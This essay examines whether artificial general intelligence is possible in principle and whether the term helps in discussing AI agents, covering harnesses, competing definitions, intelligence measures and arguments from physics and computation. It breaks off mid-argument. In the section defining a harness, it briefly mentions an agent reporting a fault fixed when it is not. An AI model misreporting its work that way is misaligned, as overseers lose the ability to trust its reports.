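# Artificial general intelligence: whether it is possible in principle, and whether the term helps in discussing AI agents

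## What do "AGI", "AI agent" and "foundation model" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a machine that can do the range of mental tasks people can do. The phrase dates from the late 1990s, when nearly every working AI system did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and a few people wanted a name for something broader. There is still no generally agreed definition. Several AI companies nevertheless say AGI is their goal, and in September 2026 senior executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said it had arrived, without specifying a definition or a test.

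Much of the current argument concerns AI agents, programs that use an AI model to work through a task over many steps. People disagree about whether a generally intelligent machine is possible, whether engineers could make one by joining enough of today's models together, and whether the term "AGI" helps anyone understand what an agent does. People easily confuse these questions, partly because the terms are loosely defined.

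### From a model to an agent

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that people can use it for many purposes. Researchers at Stanford introduced the term in 2021. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

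Suppose a website's login page lets people in when they leave the password box empty. The AI company Anthropic uses a similar fault as an example in its guide to testing agents. If a programmer describes the fault to a bare model, the model may well suggest a plausible repair. But it cannot open the project's files, so it has to guess what the code looks like, and it cannot run the program to check whether the repair works.

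An agent can do both, because a second program surrounds the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, the current folder's location and the programmer's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final message for the programmer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print a file. For a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt to the model. For the login fault, the agent might read the login code, run the existing tests, edit the line that checks the password, run the tests again, find that one now fails, and make another edit. The loop ends when the model returns a final message.

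The model itself keeps nothing between steps. In Codex, each request includes the history of the job so far, which makes the agent seem to remember what it was doing. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long job Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in and continues. Much of what looks like memory and persistence in an agent is therefore ordinary code.

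Engineers call the surrounding program a harness or sometimes a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) adopts the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. Usage is still unsettled. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some writers use "scaffold" for what engineers prepare beforehand and "harness" for the part that runs, but in practice the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold as it runs. For most purposes, one word is enough for both.

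The most careful attempt at a definition comes from Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*. Software counts as a harness if, while the task is under way, it supplies

- a loop of reasoning, action and observation
- tools for perceiving and changing the environment
- active management of what enters and leaves the context window
- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, such as a spending limit or a check that ordinary code performs

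Without the loop, the programmer gets a single answer, and without the tools, the login code does not change. The control is needed to catch an agent that reports the fault fixed when it is not.

The condition about context seems harder to defend. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines long and keeps its entire history. On a strict reading of Macedo's test it would not be a harness, yet its developers report scores on a standard set of software-repair tasks in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores come from different models and dates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a capable model can work with very little code around it.

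The harness can still matter a great deal. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a harness update can change which tools are available, how the agent manages its context, or when the loop stops, without changing the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with a standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the model and harness together. The questions "is this model generally intelligent?" and "is this agent generally intelligent?" can therefore have different answers.

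A multi-agent system is several agents that read one another's output while working on a task. One agent could reproduce the login fault, another could write the repair and a third could try to break it, while a coordinating program assigns the jobs. Each agent has its own loop and instructions, but they may all run on the same foundation model, so a team of agents doesn't necessarily combine different kinds of ability. Macedo considers using several agents a design choice, and counts one model in a loop with tools and controls as an agent.

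### Where the term came from

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do the work of a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud worried that these systems could replace the people in armies and the arms industry, leaving nobody who might tire, hesitate or refuse.

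AI researchers seem not to have noticed the name, and it came up again a few years later. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities, and worried that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but calling other systems "weak AI" seemed rude towards the people who built them, such as the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" in a different sense, concerning whether a machine really has a mind. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) announced the new term as the name of a field in *Artificial general intelligence*.

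They were contrasting it with "narrow" AI, systems that each do one specific thing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considers it a pejorative because it divided researchers into those doing the real work and everybody else. Both descriptions are probably right.

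The meaning of AGI narrowed as the term spread. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a shift from any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car, to tasks a human could do at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable ones. The best-known definition is also economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company has not kept to that wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither economically valuable work nor autonomy, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission without defining AGI.

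Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has collected several other definitions, which use different criteria. Google DeepMind defines AGI by cognitive ability, as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, defines it by the ability to learn, as a "system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data".

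A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. An agent that outperformed people at most paid occupations without supervision, but could not pick up any skill its training did not cover, would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and fail Chollet's. A system that learned any new game in minutes, but was too slow and expensive for paid work, would meet Chollet's but not OpenAI's. Toner argues that these differences would matter little if AI improved evenly, because a system would then meet all the definitions at about the same time. Actual systems are strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, so they could meet one definition years before another.

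### Generality, level, autonomy and consciousness

People often use "AGI" to cover several properties that can vary separately. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats the level of intelligence as a second dimension, independent of generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt a very wide range of requests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses generality as the only test, and so holds that AGI arrived with language models. He complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, which is a level of intelligence well beyond that of humans.

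Generality also comes in degrees. Goertzel concedes that no real system will be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction, and it is separate from generality. A spam filter may run unattended for months but do only one job, while a chatbot that answers one question at a time can be very general and have hardly any autonomy. An agent's autonomy depends heavily on its harness. Codex has settings for when the agent must ask the user's permission before running a command, and changing them would change how independently it worked on the login fault, even if the model stayed the same. "Highly autonomous" is therefore an awkward part of a definition, unless it means what a system could do if people left it alone, which is probably what OpenAI intended.

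Consciousness, in the sense of having experiences, is a separate property. Most people would say a mouse has experiences, even though it cannot do office work. Philosophers still debate whether a machine could do everything a person does at a desk without experiencing anything. None of the definitions above depends on the answer, and Gubrud set the matter aside in 1997.

### Three senses of "possible"

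Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Some tasks are impossible even in this sense. For example, no agent could tell, for every program, whether it would eventually stop running, because Alan Turing showed in 1936 that supposing such a method exists leads to a contradiction.

Something is physically possible if it contradicts neither logic nor the laws of nature. It is logically possible for an agent on Earth to edit a file on a computer on the Moon and read back the result within one second, but it is physically impossible because light needs about 2.6 seconds for the round trip.

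Practical feasibility also depends on money, time and know-how, so it changes as they do. For example, an ordinary keyboard can produce about 6.6 quadrillion eight-character passwords. At a thousand guesses a second, one machine would take roughly 210,000 years to try them all, while a million machines would take less than three months.

It is useful to read "AGI is possible in principle" as meaning that neither logic nor physics rules it out, however many resources it would take. A shortage of chips or training data is therefore not an argument against the claim. A sound argument for the claim also wouldn't establish when AGI will be built or how to build it.

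### Three questions that come apart

The questions, put more exactly, are these:

- Does any fundamental barrier, in logic or in the laws of physics, rule out AGI?
- Could joining foundation models together, through harnesses and teams of agents, produce it?
- Does calling something "AGI" make agents easier to understand, or harder?

If joining models together could produce AGI, then AGI is possible. But a person can consistently believe that a machine could match the human mind and that no arrangement of today's language models ever will. Neither belief settles whether the term "AGI" is useful.

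Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading, so he doesn't see the failings of today's models as a reason to doubt the goal. Goertzel also thinks current systems fall short, and he likes the term "AGI" well enough. Toner expects AI to go well beyond what exists now but wants to retire the term, because it lets people who mean quite different things believe they agree. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, reject it on political grounds, as a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability. That criticism could be correct even if AGI is possible in principle.

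The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. This is mainly an objection to the word "general". If "general" means good at everything, people are not generally intelligent either, and AGI in that sense is out of reach for reasons that are not specific to machines. Gopnik's point does not settle whether a machine could cover the range of mental tasks that people manage, with their own unevenness and blind spots.

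## What would make an intelligence general, and can it be measured?

Whether a machine can do the range of mental tasks that people can depends on which tasks are included, how much each one counts, and how much time and practice the machine gets. Phrases like "most cognitive tasks" and "most economically valuable work" specify nearly none of this. Several researchers have tried to be more specific, but they disagree as much about what to measure as about how to measure it.

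### Averaging over every possible environment

The most ambitious attempt leaves almost nothing off the list. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) started from experts' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An "agent" here is anything that chooses actions, including a person or a dog. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing coin tosses.

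Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its score, and the sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, called its Kolmogorov complexity. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that shrinks as the environment gets more complex, then adds up the results.

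If the shortest program that describes an environment is 10 bits long, the environment has a weight of 1 in 1,024. If it is 20 bits long, the weight is about one in a million. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. For most long random strings, no program that prints the string is much shorter than the string itself.

The environments have to be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they consider Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, to be part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial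 Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

The measure's results seem sensible in some cases, but the score depends mainly on very simple games, because the shortest programs contribute by far the most to the sum. Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded scores higher, because almost every environment has some pattern it can exploit. But Legg and Hutter are unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, which makes the measure seem poorly suited to telling whether a machine is as generally intelligent as a person.

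Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to run all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and Turing showed that no method can always tell which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. A tester could estimate the score by generating programs at random, trying the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

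A harder problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter therefore measure every program on one reference machine, an idealised computer. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a constant, because a translator program of fixed length lets the new machine run everything written for the old one. That constant, negligible for many purposes, matters here because K is in the exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

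An agent's score can change drastically with the choice of reference machine. AIXI is the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that its score on some other machine is arbitrarily close to zero. They also proved that any strategy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. AIXI scores near zero on a machine where a very short program describes a rigged environment. If the agent's first move is the one AIXI would make, it never gets any reward again, while any other first move brings full reward forever. Because the program is so short, this environment gets nearly all the weight in the score.

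Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and Legg and Hutter expected that the choice among simple machines would make little difference to the scores of very capable agents. That may well be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter describe one serious attempt that failed. The equation was meant to remove human judgements about which tasks matter, but choosing the machine still requires one.

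### Efficiency in learning

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results, so an impractically large table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. François Chollet takes nearly the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that high skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill by other means.

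A system can become skilled at one task without becoming more general if its designers build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's did, or give it huge amounts of practice. Chollet describes a simple program that stores the situations it has seen and responds to a new one by copying the action that went with the most similar stored situation. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without getting better at anything else. He also gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of the public getting access to it, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. It was also limited to a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

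Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure depends on the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, and how much built-in knowledge and practice the system needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. By his measure, the first is more intelligent, even though both now play equally well.

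This led to a test called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires background beyond basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting, which children usually have by the age of four. The organisers keep some of the puzzles private so that developers can't train on them.

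All of this is meant to hold prior knowledge equal, which is difficult with models that have read a large part of the internet. Chollet and colleagues reported that reasoning in 2025 models still depended on what their training had covered, which had created a new kind of contamination even with private puzzles. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, compares the number of moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game with the number people need. This counts experience with the game but not the training beforehand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not treat even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are much more tightly bounded than the real world.

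*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. This seems right to me as a point about ordinary usage. A retired engineer may be slow to learn a new phone and still be the best person to ask why a bridge is cracking. Chollet would call the ability to diagnose the bridge a skill, and employers often want skills.

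### People as the yardstick

Most people who talk about AGI have a comparison with humans in mind. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a grid based on that comparison. Its axes are performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the standard levels of automation for cars.

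Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A general system above the lowest level, "emerging", is

- "competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks
- "expert" at the 90th percentile
- "virtuoso" at the 99th
- "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone

Narrow systems get the same labels for performance in a single domain. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is rated virtuoso but narrow, while the general systems of 2024 were rated only emerging. The grid separates level from breadth, and autonomy has its own scale.

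The weak point is the phrase "most tasks". If it means more than half, a system at the 51st percentile on 60% of tasks is competent, but one at the 99th percentile on 45% and very poor at the rest is not. The second system might pass if a few more tasks it does well were added to the list. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who say the scheme treats generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of breadth instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the company that wrote the framework.

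Google DeepMind has since published a successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out that a system could have all ten and use them only when instructed.

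Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also use ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base the domains on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The tests include defining a positive externality, working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone, and remembering an address from earlier in the day.

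| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the totals are mainly useful for seeing how the method works. The profile is very uneven, with GPT-5 getting full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a long context window as a workaround for missing memory, like a notebook for someone with amnesia. Someone who wanted to score the model and its harness together could reasonably disagree.

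Researchers have to choose which domains to test. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the version of the human theory it cites has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. Chollet would presumably leave out different abilities. He thinks psychologists' lists of human abilities are too centred on humans to serve as a strict template, and that a test of flexibility should exclude reading and writing because people acquire them through experience. On this view, a large part of GPT-5's score measures what it had learned, which is weak evidence of how well it could learn something else.

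Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains split the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 74. If those three counted for 5% each and the others split the rest equally, it would fall to 48.5. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in every domain.

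Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to adding up the scores. A system that scored 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories would get 9 points for its speed, but a system that retains nothing new may not be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They say a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) draws attention to the arithmetic mean behind the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its ten scores is zero. That seems too harsh for a model that could do so much, but it shows how much the total depends on the averaging rule.

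Giving machines tests designed for people raises a more basic worry. When a person does well on a sample of puzzles, we can usually assume they would do well on similar puzzles outside the test. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could use a separate program for each type of test question and be next to useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to rephrase questions. That helps, but it relies on testers thinking of questions that the developers' training data doesn't cover.

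### Why nothing is best at everything

Suppose a program sees three binary digits and has to predict a fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits. The rule "repeat the third digit" is right for 8 of them. The rule "give the opposite of the third digit" is also right for 8, and so is any other rule, because each set of three digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, generalise this. If you average over all possible problems of a given kind and count each one equally, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. A method that beats the others on some problems must lose to them on the rest, so no method can be best on all problems. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher who has written a book on AGI, uses this against the broadest reading of the term. He argues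 in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025) that a system that could solve every possible problem in a fixed time is impossible.

That is correct, but it doesn't rule out more modest kinds of generality, because the theorem depends on the equal weighting. If 0000 and 1111 each turn up 40% of the time and the other 14 sequences share the remaining 20%, "repeat the last digit" is right about 89% of the time and its opposite about 11%. Our world is much more like this than like the equally weighted case, in which almost every long sequence is noise. Unsupported objects fall today as they did yesterday, and most sentences in a language follow the same grammar. A learner whose assumptions fit such regularities can do well on a huge range of real problems, though the same assumptions make it do badly on problems that hardly ever come up. Legg and Hutter defend their measure in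 the same way, since it does not weight environments equally.

In December 2025 two AI researchers argued publicly about whether even people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we can't imagine the problems that are beyond us. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and pointed out that people had invented chess and airliners. LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about vocabulary. He agreed that a person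 with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but said they would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems.

LeCun also argued that a brain can carry out only a tiny fraction of the possible functions of what the eye takes in. The same is true of any physical system. Even ten yes-or-no inputs have 2^1,024 possible functions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no physical machine could have a separate built-in method for each. If all functions count equally, as they do in the no-free-lunch theorem, nothing could ever be general. Togelius makes a more down-to-earth version of the argument, that human abilities are "a motley bunch" covering a small part of possible cognition. Like Gopnik's objection, this counts against the word "general" but leaves open whether a machine could have the same abilities.

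Hassabis's criterion has the opposite fault of admitting too much. Given unlimited time and memory, a program that blindly tries every possible solution can solve any problem whose answers a computer can check, but nobody would call it intelligent. LeCun is right that the criterion has to include efficiency, so we should ask how well a system does on the problems it is likely to face, with the time and memory it will have.

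### General relative to what?

Suppose agent A is excellent at answering questions and writing code but nearly useless at operating unfamiliar software, while agent B is mediocre at the first two and excellent at the third. Which agent is better overall depends on how much of each kind of work there is.

| | Questions | Code | Unfamiliar software | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
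| B's score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | | |
| First set of weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Second set of weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

A wins under the first set of weights and B under the second. B overtakes A once unfamiliar software makes up about 27% of the work. Either set could be reasonable. The first might suit a company that mostly answers customers' questions, and the second might suit one that keeps changing its systems.

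Majumdar (2026) builds a theory on this kind of dependence in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that "this agent is an AGI" has no definite meaning until you specify a family of tasks, a task distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time, practice and tool use. Changing the budget, like changing the weights, can change the result. An agent that solves 90% of tasks in an hour but 30% in a minute can pass or fail depending on the time allowed.

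The definition has nine conditions. The central one is breadth, which requires the agent to have at least a stated probability, say 95%, of reaching a pass mark on a task drawn at random from the distribution. Others concern learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, coping with small changes, and predicting accurately how likely the agent is to succeed. Some conditions are odd. One requires that access to tools improve the agent's average score by a set amount, so an agent that was already perfect without tools would not count as an AGI.

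Majumdar concludes from this that a claim of AGI is undefined unless it specifies the task distribution, that a small shift in the distribution can mean a system no longer counts as AGI, and that no computer program can reliably certify that a system is AGI.

The theorem that the verdict depends on the distribution is true but very easy to prove. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task that the agent does well with one containing only a task that it does badly, and sets the pass marks in between. Neither distribution is a plausible test of generality, so the theorem doesn't show that reasonable distributions will give different verdicts on a given agent. They may do so for an agent with very uneven abilities, like agent A, but may agree about a more even one.

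Another of Majumdar's theorems shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average an agent can get under any weighting is its score on its worst task. Majumdar reads this as ruling out AGI independent of a task distribution, but it also allows claims about an agent that hold under every weighting. In the example, agent B always averages at least 0.6, while agent A's average can fall to 0.1. You still have to specify the tasks, but you don't have to agree on how much each one matters.

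The claim that small shifts can destroy generality is overstated. Majumdar writes of "arbitrarily small" changes, but the proof only covers shifts larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the agent may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails none, more than 5% of the work has to change before it can stop counting as general. If it currently fails 4%, a change of just over 1% can be enough. The same is true of any pass mark, so this hardly shows that generality is especially fragile.

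A related theorem about robustness seems to be wrong as stated. According to the theorem, an agent fails the robustness condition if a small change to the tasks hurts it on any share of them, however small. But the condition allows the agent to fail on some share of tasks. If that share is 5% and the change hurts the agent on only 1%, the agent passes. The proof works only when the allowed share is zero.

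The result about certification relies on Rice's theorem, which holds that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem applies to programs in general, including those that run forever, but Majumdar's agents have a limited budget, so they stop. For a finite list of tasks, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them and check the results. This might take enormous resources, but Majumdar's argument requires it to be impossible even in principle. A tester can also take a sample. If an agent failed at least 5% of the time, its chance of passing 59 randomly chosen tasks in a row would be under 5%. This only supports a claim about the distribution the tasks came from, but that is the kind of claim Majumdar recommends making.

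This leaves the original point that a claim about generality needs a list of tasks and a budget. I think calling a claim without them "undefined" is still too strong, because people usually leave such details to context, as they do when they call a car fast. Majumdar's own framework also allows a claim to cover a whole class of distributions, so nobody has to settle on one. The exact weights matter only if a system passes under some of the mixes of tasks that people would seriously propose and fails under others. In that case, calling it "AGI" without naming the mix will mislead somebody.

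Togelius's best attempt to make the term usable defines AGI as a system that could do about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. But he points out that technology changes which tasks are important, a problem that fixing the weights doesn't solve. Monks once made a living by copying manuscripts, and typesetting was a job until desktop publishing. If you take the definition literally, Togelius says, we have already reached AGI several times. Freezing the list of tasks at a given date would give the term a new meaning with each new list, and nobody could run a test that included every task that ever becomes important.

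The frozen list seems better to me than Togelius allows. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that they revise every so often, and the result is still useful. Someone could check the claim that a system is "able to do 90% of the desk work that people were paid for in January 2025", and it would be very important if true. It would be weaker evidence about the system's ability to do jobs that don't exist yet. The best evidence for that is probably how quickly the system learns tasks it has never seen, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

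## Why do many hold that nothing in principle rules out AGI?

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about whether people have general intelligence, but both expect machines to match human abilities eventually. Many researchers agree, including some who think current methods won't achieve this. They rely mainly on four arguments: that brains exist, that computers can simulate physical systems, that engineers could emulate a brain, and that unguided evolution produced intelligence. All four are about matching human abilities, so they don't depend on whether human intelligence is fully general.

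### Argument 1: brains exist

1. People can do the range of mental tasks that people can do.
2. They do it with their brains and bodies, which are physical systems.
3. If a physical system can arise naturally, no law of nature forbids making one of the same kind on purpose.
4. So no law of nature forbids an artificial system that can do the range of mental tasks people can.

The evidence favours the claim that brains and bodies do all of our thinking, since anaesthetics, strokes and tumours change how people think by physical means. People who believe that a non-physical soul does part of our thinking will reject this claim. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for the kind in which something non-physical changes what the brain does and engineers could never reproduce it. Even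 Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, accept that people are physical and describe their own position as strict materialism.

The argument that people could make such a system on purpose only requires making another system of the same kind as a human brain, which human reproduction already does. It does not require an exact copy of a particular person's brain, which is impossible because quantum theory forbids perfectly copying an unknown quantum state.

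This argument seems sound to me, but it establishes very little, because a brain grown from human cells in a laboratory would satisfy its conclusion. Most people who ask about AGI want to know whether a computer could have general intelligence.

### Argument 2: computers can simulate physical systems

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed what people now call the Church-Turing thesis. In Turing's version, a Turing machine could work out any answer that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure with unlimited paper and time. So could an ordinary computer with enough memory.

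There is no universally accepted proof of the Church-Turing thesis, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. The main evidence for the thesis is that logicians defined the idea in very different ways and then proved that all their definitions cover the same functions.

The thesis only concerns people following rules. A brain may do other things, so the thesis doesn't show that a computer can do whatever a brain does, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version: a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any physical system that could be realised with finite resources. He showed that a Turing machine can't meet this standard for quantum systems if "perfectly" is taken strictly, and introduced the universal quantum computer as a machine that could.

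The argument for AGI then goes as follows:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to the laws of physics.
3. A universal computer can simulate any such system as closely as you like.
4. So a universal computer can simulate a brain as closely as you like.

Part of this is a theorem. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after a time t is

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

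Here ψ(0) is the starting state, H describes the energies and interactions in the system, and ħ is a constant of nature. If the system has a finite number of distinguishable states, H is a finite table of numbers. A computer that has H and the starting state can calculate ψ(t) to any precision. Both ordinary and quantum computers can do this, but an ordinary one may need vastly more time and memory. A brain isn't isolated, so the simulation would also have to include its surroundings or supply it with realistic inputs.

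The rest is conjecture, because nobody has proved that a finite number of states is enough to describe everything relevant in a brain, or that quantum mechanics is the right theory for all of it. Deutsch says the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics, while Landgrebe and Smith call his principle a conjecture. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a principle can follow from the known laws and still be false if those laws are incomplete. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks they are incomplete in a way that matters for the mind, partly because of Gödel's theorem.

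Even if the argument works, it shows only what is possible in principle. An exact description of 300 particles with two states each can require 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that a brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and they object mainly that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting state for a living brain.

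### Argument 3: engineers could emulate a brain

A useful simulation might not need anything like that much detail. Engineers simulate aircraft without tracking every atom, and a model of neurons and their connections might similarly be enough to reproduce how a person behaves. Chalmers uses this idea in an argument that aims to show more than possibility:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
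3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
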